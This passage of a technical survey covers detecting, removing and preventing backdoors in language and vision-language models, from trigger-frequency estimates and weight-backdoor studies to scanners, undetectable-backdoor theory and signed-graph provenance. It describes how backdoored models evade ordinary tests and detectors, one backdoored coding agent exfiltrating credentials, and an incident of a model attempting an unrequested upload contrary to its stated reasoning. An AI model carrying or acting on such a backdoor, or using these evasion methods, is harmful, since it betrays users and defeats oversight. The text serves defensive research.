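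A test that can tell a parent from a grandparent would also help. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one that combines changes in the weights with changes in the answers. In families of ResNet-18 image classifiers, scores clustered around 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and below 0.20 for unrelated models. The test was also tried on image generators and language models, but not on VLMs. In a case like Llama3-V, a score in the grandparent range against Llama 3 would suggest an undisclosed model in between, though the user would still have to identify it.

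## Testing for hidden triggers

A model can pass all the earlier checks and still have a backdoor. Its files, code and graph may match the published release even though the provider or a repackager trained its weights to respond to a trigger. Reviewers may also have missed an extra operation in the code. The remaining option is to run the model and look for signs of a trigger in its answers or hidden states.

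### How likely a benchmark is to contain the trigger

A benchmark can expose a backdoor only if one of its prompts activates it. If the trigger occurs in a fraction p of ordinary prompts, the chance that n random prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The FineVision test that Briglia and colleagues used has 20,559 questions. If a trigger occurs once in a million prompts, the chance that at least one of those questions contains it is 1 − 0.999999²⁰⁵⁵⁹, or about 2%.

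| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that 20,559 prompts include it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 19% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.002% | About 3 billion |

A common trigger word such as "image" belongs near the top of the table, where a few ordinary questions are enough to reveal it. A benchmark that contains a rare trigger may still not reveal it, because one wrong answer in 20,559 lowers the score by 0.005 percentage points, which nobody would notice without reading the individual answers.

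These frequencies describe how easily a tester could find the trigger by accident, not how likely an attacker is to use it.

Some triggers are more complicated than a single word. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several parts of a trigger appear together, which makes accidental activation much rarer. It also describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that splits its trigger into short strings spread across a conversation, so testing each message separately would miss it.

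In a VLM, the trigger can also be in the picture. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on these models, covers triggers in one type of input and triggers that combine both. Suppose a combined trigger needs a mark found in one picture in 1,000 and a phrase found in one question in 1,000. If the two occur independently, only one prompt in a million activates the backdoor.

The altered answer may look normal too. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents two attacks on VLMs, TrojVLM and VLOOD, that are designed to keep the altered answers coherent and consistent with the picture. Testers therefore have to check whether answers are correct, because looking for garbled text would not be enough.

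Many backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble their trigger, which makes testing easier. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested this with random selections of a trigger's tokens. In a small Gemma model, a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time, though Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. But an attacker can train a model to ignore approximate triggers, so testers cannot rely on this.

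### Weight backdoors that pass ordinary tests

A backdoor may have little effect on a language model's ordinary behaviour. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the parameters in Microsoft's Phi-2. On eight reference prompts, the altered and original models gave the same most likely next token at every position. Eight prompts are a very small test, but comparing the two models' weights gave much clearer evidence. The most heavily changed row of weights was 226 standard deviations above the average row.

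In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters. They changed only 0.019% of the parameters, all in a built-in memory component, and did not change the computational graph. The trigger was the meaningless string "ZQV-7192". They measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from two standard collections, and trained a separate altered copy for each collection.

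| Model and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered models complied no more often than the original, so they would have passed an ordinary safety test. On 100 harmless factual questions, the AdvBench copy answered 84 correctly and the original 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fogel and colleagues also wrote a program that checks the files against the publisher's signed list, and it rejected the altered model because the change came after signing.

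The damage can be greater when a model controls other software. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes running an altered 7B model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model sent the project's credentials to the attacker. Help Net Security identifies the model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reports that the company needed only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. This demonstration used one model, so it does not show how common such backdoors are or how often they would work.

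### Replaying a suspicious action

An incident can give testers a better starting point than random prompts. In October 2026, the AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address. Cohere had asked it only to write a detection rule, and the model had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use tools. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection.

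In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point replayed one situation 64 times. Wes reports that the destinations for the data varied. This fits a confused model better than a backdoor that simply sends data to one address, but it doesn't rule out a more complicated backdoor. Because the replays tested only that situation, they provide little evidence about triggers in others.

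Replaying the prompt with the same model and settings is a good first response to a suspicious answer. Keeping these fixed, the tester can then remove parts of the prompt to find out which part causes the behaviour.

### Looking for sudden changes in the hidden states

Briglia and colleagues tested a way to detect their own steering attack while the model is running, without knowing the trigger. In a normal computation, neighbouring layers tend to produce similar hidden states. Adding a steering vector can disrupt this pattern, so the detector measures the cosine similarity between the hidden states of successive layers.

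The earlier three-number example shows the effect. Suppose the previous layer's hidden state is (0.9, −0.2, 1.0). Without the trigger, the next layer's is (0.8, −0.3, 1.1), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.99. With the trigger, the next layer's is (−0.2, 1.7, 1.6), and the similarity falls to 0.34.

To set up the detector, the user runs the model on clean inputs, records the similarities, and trains an isolation forest on them to learn what is normal. This method repeatedly splits the data at random points, and an unusual example typically ends up alone after fewer splits than a normal one. The user then chooses a threshold using separate clean examples, and the detector flags any later input whose score is beyond it.

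The table shows Briglia and colleagues' results, with false alarms scaled to a service that receives 100,000 clean queries a day. For BLIP, this test used the Cyrillic "о" as the trigger, not the words "male" and "female" from the main search experiment.

| | BLIP | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cyrillic "о" | "image" or "images" |
| Similarity measurements per input | 12 | 108 |
| Triggered inputs detected | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |
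| False-alarm rate | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| False alarms per 100,000 clean queries | 9,930 | 2,600 |
| Trigger correctly identified as the main cause | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Alarm stopped when the identified word was removed or corrected | 87.8% | 98.2% |

Even Qwen3-VL's lower rate would produce too many alarms for people to investigate individually. If ten of the day's queries contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 2,610 alarms, and only about one in 260 would be real. The estimated rate comes from 500 clean prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1.4% to 4.4%, or 1,400 to 4,400 false alarms a day.

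Identifying the word that caused each alarm makes the detector more useful, because a service could then group its alarms by word and investigate any unusual word that keeps appearing. This would work less well for a trigger that an attacker used only once.

Qwen3-VL's false-alarm rate comes from prompts without the trigger word "image", so it doesn't show whether that word would also raise alarms in an unaltered model. A user can check a suspected word by running the same prompts through a trusted copy of the model, if one exists. An alarm in both copies would suggest that the word is merely unusual rather than a backdoor trigger.

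Briglia and colleagues warn that an attacker who anticipated the detector could design a backdoor that disturbs the hidden states less. They tested the detector only on their own architectural attack, so its performance on weight backdoors is unknown.

The detector also learns what is normal from the suspect model. This is reasonable if the backdoor stays inactive during calibration. But if the calibration questions often contain the trigger, the detector may learn to treat the altered behaviour as normal. A trigger word like "image" could easily cause this problem in a set of questions about pictures.

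Users should collect their own calibration prompts rather than accept a set from the provider, and check the answers for errors. A baseline from a trusted copy of the model would be even better. If the suspected change is only in the code, a user who has a reference implementation can run the model on it instead.

### Scanning language models for a trigger

Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger before anyone deploys the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models with backdoors often memorise the examples that taught them the hidden behaviour. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, collects its output under 510 generation settings, and searches that output for repeated fragments that might be part of a trigger.

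Next, the scanner adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs:

- The fragment's tokens mostly influence one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs greatly from the answer to the same prompt without the fragment.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's next token is. It is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely, and falls to zero if a trigger makes one token certain. A backdoor that always gives the same reply is therefore easier to detect from entropy than one that writes different pieces of insecure code.

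According to AI News, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that produce insecure code.

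Other researchers have had mixed results getting models to reveal their training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered free generation, not Microsoft's complete scanner.

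Tanveer tried a smaller version of the same idea on two altered models. One had learned its backdoor from training examples, and 31 of 39 generated texts contained the hidden reply, but none contained the trigger. The other's backdoor was made by editing the weights directly, and neither the reply nor the trigger appeared. An architectural backdoor added after training would also leave no training examples to find, because the model never learned from any.

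Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the company has not tried the scanner on multimodal models. A user could try it on the language part of a VLM, but an image trigger would be hard to recover this way because the model outputs only text.

**Neural Sentinel.** Tanveer's own scanner, Neural Sentinel, tries rare and special tokens and checks whether any of them makes the model request an action, such as opening a program. Its possible verdicts are "backdoored", "suspicious" and "clean". In a test on 22 models, it gave these results:

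| Actual state | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models with backdoors | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The "backdoored" verdict was useful in this test, but the scanner called every clean model "suspicious", so that verdict gave the user no reason to reject a model, and the scanner could not clear any model for use. Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules on some of these models, so the scanner may do worse on new ones. Because its strongest verdict requires evidence of a requested action, it could easily miss a VLM that only misdescribes pictures.

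Comparing weights can also flag harmless changes. Tanveer's weight check flagged both a harmless fine-tuned model and one with a backdoor, with maximum scores of 14.08 and 14.64 standard deviations. The check can show where someone changed the weights, but the user still has to find out why.

An exhaustive search is possible only for the simplest triggers. With one prompt per test, trying every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary takes 32,000 runs, and trying every ordered pair takes more than a billion. A trigger may also depend on the question or the picture.

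Researchers can detect backdoors much more reliably when they already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switch language after a trigger. Patterns in the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. This result helps explain how the backdoor works, but it doesn't show how to find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

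Some detectors can recognise when a model switches to its hidden behaviour, even without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites tests in which such detectors achieved an AUROC above 99%, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered example higher than a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC doesn't give the false-alarm rate at a particular threshold, and the result may not carry over to another model or to an attacker who knows about the detector.

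### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, under standard assumptions from cryptography. They studied classifiers that answer either −1 or 1. Honest training produces a classifier h, while the attacker produces an altered classifier g and a secret key. For any input x, someone with the key can find a nearby input x′ such that

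g(x′) = −g(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish g from h noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem size n, such as n² or n³.

| What the tester can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers (black-box access) | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
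| The weights, architecture and training data (white-box access) | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| The same | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU features | Sparse PCA, a problem of finding a hidden pattern in noisy data, is hard |

A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a grid with many dimensions, and many newer encryption systems rely on their difficulty. Cosine and ReLU are nonlinear functions. "Random" means that the weights of the network's first layer are random and untrained.

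In the black-box result, the altered classifier changes its answer only when part of the input is a valid digital signature, which nobody can feasibly forge without the signing key. A tester could therefore try any practical number of inputs without finding one that activates the backdoor.

Code review or a graph comparison could still reveal a backdoor that no amount of testing would activate, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the code. The theorem covers classifiers, but the same kind of signature check could also work in a VLM.

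The white-box results are stronger but cover far fewer models. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the agreed data, changing only how the network's random weights are drawn. No efficient program can distinguish the resulting weights from weights without a backdoor. The backdoor has one weakness. The attacker activates it by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who compares a triggered input with its original can recover the key.

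The white-box theorems do not cover LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, which have many extensively trained layers and none left at its random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this part of their work as a proof of concept and leave open whether these backdoors would survive further training. It is unknown whether someone could hide a backdoor in a VLM so well that a person with full access to its weights could not detect it.

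More broadly, they proved that no efficient test can catch every backdoor in a classifier. Particular backdoors can still be easy to find, as the scanners' successes show.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems rely on the problems in the table having no polynomial-time solution. They don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. An algorithm can be faster than exponential but still much slower than polynomial. For example, when n = 10,000, 2 to the power of √n is about 10³⁰ steps, while n³ is only 10¹².

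An algorithm that runs in less than exponential time would therefore not by itself refute the three assumptions, though an attacker might need longer keys for the same practical protection. Nobody has proved any of the three, and a proof that P equals NP would refute them all. Whether P equals NP is still an open question.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averaging its answers. Suppose a classifier answers 1 everywhere except in a narrow band, where it answers −1. If 1% of the noisy copies fall in the band, the average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, so the final answer is still 1.

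Averaging a model's outputs over copies of the input with random noise added provably protects against a trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. The averaged model also provably remains accurate if the correct answers and the data vary smoothly enough. The user needs to know roughly how large the trigger could be to choose the noise level, because more noise protects against larger triggers but makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

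Adding noise to an image could disable a faint mark that acts as a trigger, but not a trigger in the question. Some text triggers can be removed more simply. For example, replacing look-alike letters in words that mix alphabets would remove the Cyrillic "о" from an English prompt without changing ordinary Russian text.

Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor, even one in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes it. Such a model would seem strange to its recipient, though, because fine-tuning would have no effect. Real backdoors can also survive ordinary training. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training failed to remove backdoors and training on adversarial examples made them harder to detect.

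A more promising method is to add a known backdoor and then train the model to forget it, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. Daniel Vaughan (2026) summarises a study of 115 experiments, where the method erased the original backdoor in 56% of cases. A second round removed almost all the rest.

Compression can also disrupt a backdoor. After Tanveer rounded the weights of three models with working backdoors to 4-bit precision, none produced the full hidden output in the test. But he did not use the standard compression formats, and an attacker could design a backdoor to survive rounding. Results for the full-precision model may not apply to a compressed version, so users should test the version they plan to run.

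Researchers testing any of these methods can confirm that a backdoor has been removed because they know its trigger, but a user who never found the trigger cannot run the same test. For that user, a method's success rate on known backdoors is useful evidence only if the unknown backdoor is similar to them.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider preventing hidden triggers by requiring the provider to prove that it followed an agreed training procedure. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and code, because their white-box attack changes only the random numbers. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than training, and the user would have to specify the whole procedure in advance.

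## Provenance schemes that could cover the architecture

One competent party could export a model's graph, compare it with a reference, explain every difference and sign a record of the results, so that other users wouldn't have to repeat the work. But most signatures in use today cover files, and a dishonest provider can sign an altered file as easily as a clean one. The table shows what each scheme's statement asserts, who makes it, and whether a provider could satisfy it even if the model has a backdoor.

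| Scheme | What the statement asserts | Who makes it | Could a provider satisfy it with a backdoor in the architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed graph | The model should perform exactly these operations | An expert who has checked the graph | Yes, if the provider supplies the graph |
| Build record | This process made the model from these inputs | Whoever ran the process | Yes |
| Bill of materials | The model has these parts and settings | The provider, or a tool that reads the provider's files | Yes |
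| Independent rebuild | The published source produces this graph or file | A second party | Yes, if the source contains the backdoor |
| Hardware attestation | This software was running on a genuine chip | The chip | Yes, if the software contains the backdoor |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This answer came from this architecture and these weights | Whoever runs the model | Only if the published architecture contains the backdoor |

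### Signed graphs

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) proposed a "trusted computational graph" as a defence against an attack on training code. The attacker alters the code that computes the loss so that it creates examples containing the backdoor trigger during training and adds terms to the loss. The model then learns the backdoor even though its training data are clean. Each added term requires another pass through the model, which changes the computational graph.

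To prevent this, an expert builds and checks the correct graph, serialises it (writes it to a file in a fixed form) and signs it. The training software then compares its own graph with the signed one at every iteration, because the attack can work even if it runs in only some iterations. Counting the loss functions is not enough, because malicious code can compute a loss without calling a loss function.

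The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and cannot tamper with the signed graph. Code that updated the model without changing the graph would evade the defence, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov know of no efficient way to do this while keeping the model accurate.

For a released VLM, the signature should cover the graph that turns an image and a question into scores for the next token. The user would check that graph when loading the model. The check has to cover every path through the model, rather than every training iteration.

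Neither assumption holds against a dishonest original provider. It controls all the modeling code and could export its altered model, sign the resulting graph and publish both. Every user's copy would then match the signed graph. The signature has to come from someone else who has compared the graph with the published description.

A common graph format would let different people check the same reference. ONNX is a reasonable starting point because it is independent of the hardware, as Childress and colleagues note, numbers the versions of its operators and allows variable input sizes. A signed reference would also need:

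- a single way to write each graph, so that two honest exports have the same checksum
- every branch, with the cache as a declared input
- standard operations in place of custom kernels, which hide their contents
- the value of every stored constant that is not a learned weight.

The constants matter because Briglia and colleagues stored their steering vector outside the list of trainable parameters, so some common inspection tools would not show it.

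One way to get the same checksum from two honest exports is to compute a checksum for each operation from those of its inputs:

c(v) = H(operation ‖ settings ‖ c(u₁) ‖ … ‖ c(uₖ))

Here v is an operation, and u₁ to uₖ are the items that supply its inputs. A learned weight contributes its name and shape, and a stored constant contributes its values. The checksum of the final operation then depends on every operation, connection and stored constant that can affect the answer, but not on the values of the learned weights, variable names or the order in which the exporter wrote the operations.

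Suppose L is the output of layer 14 in LLaVA, where Briglia and colleagues added their refusal vector. In the clean graph, the next layer receives c(L). In the altered graph, it receives H(add ‖ c(L) ‖ c(s·T)), where s·T is the steering vector multiplied by the trigger detector's output. Every later checksum on that path also changes, and the first difference shows where the addition is. Equivalent operations such as addmm and linear would also produce different checksums, so the signer must rewrite both graphs in a common form before computing them.

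### Build records

Build records are the provenance records of ordinary software. SLSA is a framework for them, and they can use in-toto, as OpenSSF model signatures do. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that a party can sign:

- An integrity claim gives the model's checksum.
- A provenance claim states that a particular process made the model from particular inputs.
- A property claim can state anything else about the model, such as its score on a benchmark.

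A provenance claim can include the checksum of the modeling file among its inputs. The checksum identifies the code that defines the architecture but does not describe what that code computes, so a dishonest original provider could publish an accurate build record that lists its altered file.

Build records are more useful against other attackers. If a repackager records the original weights, the conversion tool and its settings, users can repeat the conversion. If a version of the tool is later found to have added backdoors, the records show which models it converted. CoSAI recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change it in between.

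Some research systems create these records automatically. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes AIBoMGen, which, during training, signs a record of the datasets, software environment and checksums. Laminator and AICert add evidence from secure hardware, and Atlas combines such evidence with a public log. This makes it harder for a provider to lie about the process, but the process can still include altered code.

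Few of these systems are ready for routine use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to monitor and document AI systems, including provenance records. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic production settings.

CoSAI's roadmap has three levels of maturity. At the first, a signature protects the model as an opaque file. At the second, signatures link each model to the ones it came from. At the third, signed records describe the model's development and properties in a form that software can check against a company's own rules. OpenSSF plans to add signed provenance records to its model-signing software.

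None of the three levels mentions the computational graph, but the format could be extended to include it. CoSAI notes that its statements can include new kinds of content and that other parties can add separate claims about a model. A claim that a model's graph matches a particular reference would be a property claim. CoSAI also suggests that model hubs could check existing claims and issue their own, so a hub could sign statements about graphs.

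### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's parts, settings, datasets and licences. The two main standards are CycloneDX and SPDX. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX became an international standard in December 2025 (Ecma International, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification*, 2025).

CycloneDX and SPDX both have fields for the architecture. The table draws on CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* and software documentation, and on the *hyperparameter* and *typeOfModel* pages of the SPDX specification.

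| Standard | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX | Architecture and architecture family | Any text |
| CycloneDX | Layers, hidden size, attention heads, activation function | One value each, such as 32 layers |
| CycloneDX | Parameter count | A rounded figure, such as "7B" |
| CycloneDX | Chat template | The template as text |
| SPDX | Type of model | Any text, such as "supervised" |
| SPDX | Hyperparameters | Named values, such as the number of layers |

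Adding a steering vector to one layer would not change any of these values. The chat template field is more useful because a user could compare a repackager's template with the one in a bill signed by the original provider.

OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, is more ambitious. According to the guide, a bill of materials can describe the network's layers and attention mechanisms, and it treats a model repository as a software package that includes any Python code. But the provider still supplies the description of the layers. A bill that listed every file with its checksum would show which code the provider shipped, as an ordinary file signature does.

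The standards do little to ensure that the architecture fields are correct. One conformance rule in SPDX's AI profile requires each record to include a licence. The draft ISO/IEC version of SPDX lists separate compliance points for AI and build information, so an AI record can comply without including build information. The CycloneDX taxonomy defines hidden size as a "hyperparameter", but an example in the same document lists it under "parameter", so software that looked for the defined name would miss the value.

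Erfan and colleagues measured how complete these bills are. They used a tool from OWASP, a software-security foundation, to generate bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average score was 54.3 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Every bill earned 20 points for basic format fields such as a serial number, which don't describe the model. Only 25.4% included hyperparameters, and only 211, or 0.22%, had a meaningful description.

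These figures probably make the publishers look worse than they are. Several fields, including intended use and performance metrics, were empty in all 97,940 bills. Many Hugging Face model cards discuss these subjects, so the tool probably failed to extract the information. The score also measures only whether a field has a value, so a dishonest provider could fill in every field and score higher than an honest one that left some blank.

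CycloneDX can record the results of outside checks. According to its overview, its declarations can include claims, counter-claims, evidence and the names of signatories. A reviewer could use these to record that a model's graph does not match its description, but someone would have to compare the two first.

### Independent confirmation

A second party can download the published source, repeat a step and sign a statement that the result matches the provider's. This works better for some steps than for others.

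- **Exporting the graph.** With the same software versions and sample inputs, two exports should contain the same operations and connections.
- **Converting the weights without compression.** This only rearranges the numbers, so the second party should get identical values.
- **Compressing the weights.** Liu and Tsai's experiments show that exact reproduction is often possible, but only with details that repackagers rarely publish.
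- **Training.** An exact repeat is usually impractical. Providers rarely release all their data, the cost is enormous, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that results on graphics processors depend on the hardware and on randomness in the operating system.

The second party should get its export software independently. Childress and colleagues report cases in which tampered export tools added dormant branches to clean models while saving them.

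A successful re-export confirms only that the graph matches the source code. If the provider's source code contains a trigger detector, an honest second party will export the detector too and can truthfully sign that the results match. To expose the detector, the second party has to compare the graph with one built from the technical report or a reference implementation.

Cryptographic proofs might eventually let verifiers avoid repeating some of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents such proofs for language models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Answering a 512-token challenge took the prover from 15.7 seconds for the smallest model to 130.6 seconds for the largest, though some of these times are estimates and they cover only part of the work. At the largest model's rate, proving a whole training run of a trillion tokens would take one machine about 8,000 years, so in practice a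 verifier could check only samples.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can prove what software they are running. The chip computes a measurement of the software, essentially a checksum, and signs it with a key built into the hardware. A remote user can then check the signature and compare the measurement with the expected value.

The Weight Custody Manifest, released in September 2026 by the company OPAQUE, uses this method to control access to model weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. The weights arrive encrypted. To get the decryption key, the customer's machine must respond to a single-use challenge with signed measurements from its processor and, if required, its graphics chip. A separate service releases the key only if the measurements match conditions set by the model's builder.

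This protects the builder from the customer, but a user worried about a backdoor needs protection from the builder. It could also make that user worse off, because a customer who never sees the decrypted weights cannot compare them with a base model.

The same hardware could help users who query a model on another company's servers. Attestation can show that the server is running a version of the code the user has already reviewed, but not that the code is free of backdoors, because the chip will measure and sign a modeling file whether or not it has been altered.

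OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is weaker evidence because it uses synthetic measurements and skips the cryptographic checks on the graphics chip. Pogorelec notes that an attacker who has extracted the key from the chip can produce signatures that look the same as genuine ones, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such hardware.

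### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, someone can prove a statement without revealing the secret data behind it. For AI models, the secret is usually the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It also publishes a circuit, which expresses the model's operations as equations. With each answer y to an input x, the provider sends a proof that

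y = f(x, W),

where f is the public circuit and W is the committed weights.

An extra steering operation would have to appear in the circuit, where anyone could find it. If the provider secretly ran different code that changed the answer, it could not produce a valid proof for the new answer.

*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer's computation separately and links the layers through commitments to the hidden states between them. In the earlier three-number example, suppose one layer's proof ends with the hidden state (0.8, −0.3, 1.1). If secret code then adds the steering vector, the next layer starts from (−0.2, 1.7, 1.6). The commitments no longer match, so the user's software rejects the answer. The software also checks the weight commitment against the announced model. The proofs take about 6.9 kB per layer for hidden states of up to 768 numbers, whereas LLaVA's have 4,096.

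Proof systems can check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. To check that A·W = Y, a verifier can choose a random vector r and test whether A·(W·r) = Y·r, which takes far fewer multiplications. A wrong Y will almost certainly fail. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a construction in which the number of equations for multiplying an a × n matrix by an n × b matrix grows as an + nb. For 512 tokens and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, that expression is about 19 million, while direct calculation takes 8.6 billion multiplications.

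The same paper presents a framework that can support DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. The proof's size and the time needed to check it stay constant as the model grows. This keeps the user's computation low, but the provider still needs more computation for larger models.

The time needed to generate proofs is the main obstacle. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B. Proving one inference took 388.3 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. A service with 100,000 queries a day would need about 450 machines running continuously to prove every answer. Proving one answer in 1,000 would take a single machine about 11 hours a day, but each triggered answer would have only a 0.1% chance of being caught.

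The paper's own protocol is far faster. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along a path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM. Checking a path gives weaker protection than proving the whole computation, because the path could miss a change to a few values. A steering vector should be easier to catch, since it usually changes most of the numbers in a hidden state.

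All these timings are for language models. A VLM would need a larger circuit to cover its image encoder, and a single image in LLaVA takes 576 token positions, more than the 512-token challenge in *zkLLMPoT*.

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model gains little from these proofs, because they can run the public architecture themselves. The proofs are useful when another company runs the model. If the weights are public, the user can compute the commitment from them and check that the company is using those weights. A backdoor in the weights would still pass, because the proof covers whatever the committed weights compute.

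### Legal and procurement rules

OWASP CycloneDX presents bills of materials as a way to document compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act, and with a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. Nirujan and colleagues summarise the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems as risk management, continuous logging and record-keeping, robustness to unexpected conditions, and human oversight. Their list does not include a signed graph, though one could support some of these requirements.

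Buyers can set stricter rules themselves. CoSAI's example is a company policy of rejecting models in pickle format. A similar policy could require an independent statement about the graph of any model that needs provider-supplied code.

### The smallest statement that would expose the VLM backdoor

Briglia and colleagues' backdoor adds a few operations and a stored vector to the modeling code and leaves the learned weights unchanged. A signed statement could expose it with five fields:

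| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Artifact | The checksum of every file, including code and configuration |
| Reference | The checksum of a graph that the signer has reviewed |
| Coverage | The export tool, its version and the kinds of input tested |
| Result | A list of every difference in operations, connections or stored constants, with a reason for each |
| Signer | The identity of someone independent of the provider and any repackager |

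In effect, the signer states that the graph of artifact D matches reference R except for the listed differences. For the disguised detector, the list would contain eight extra operations and two extra constants, including a comparison of every token with an unexplained number. An honest signer could not justify these. Briglia and colleagues suggest that an attacker could evade their runtime detector by spreading the steering over several layers, but this would only make the list longer.

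The statement needs all five fields. Without the artifact's checksums, a provider could display a genuine statement beside a different model. The coverage field tells users whether the signer's tests included multiple images or long prompts. The comparison has to include constants because some changes alter only a constant. For example, Qwen3-VL already compares token IDs with its image placeholder's ID, and someone could change that ID without adding an operation.

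The best signer is usually the organisation that maintains the reference implementation, as Hugging Face does for many architectures. Fine-tuned copies normally have the same graph, so the organisation could review each reference graph once and automatically compare new uploads with it. If the model's provider wrote the library code, someone else should review the reference graph.

When an architecture has a trusted reference implementation, users can avoid the problem more simply by running the weights in that implementation. The statement is most valuable for a new architecture that still needs the provider's code, but it also takes the most work there because the signer has to build the reference implementation from the technical report.

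Several gaps would remain:

- A weight backdoor does not change the graph, so the statement would not expose it.
- The checksums identify the tokenizer and chat template, but the graph comparison does not examine what they do.
- The user's own software may differ from the signer's. A malicious Python package, compiler or custom kernel could add the backdoor later. Exporting the graph again on the user's machine would expose the package, but not necessarily the compiler or kernel.
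- The modeling code could behave differently during export, or the backdoor could need an input size that the signer did not test.
- The signer could miss a hidden operation in the reference or knowingly sign a false statement. CoSAI's remedy is to stop trusting a signer who makes false claims, but somebody has to discover the backdoor first.
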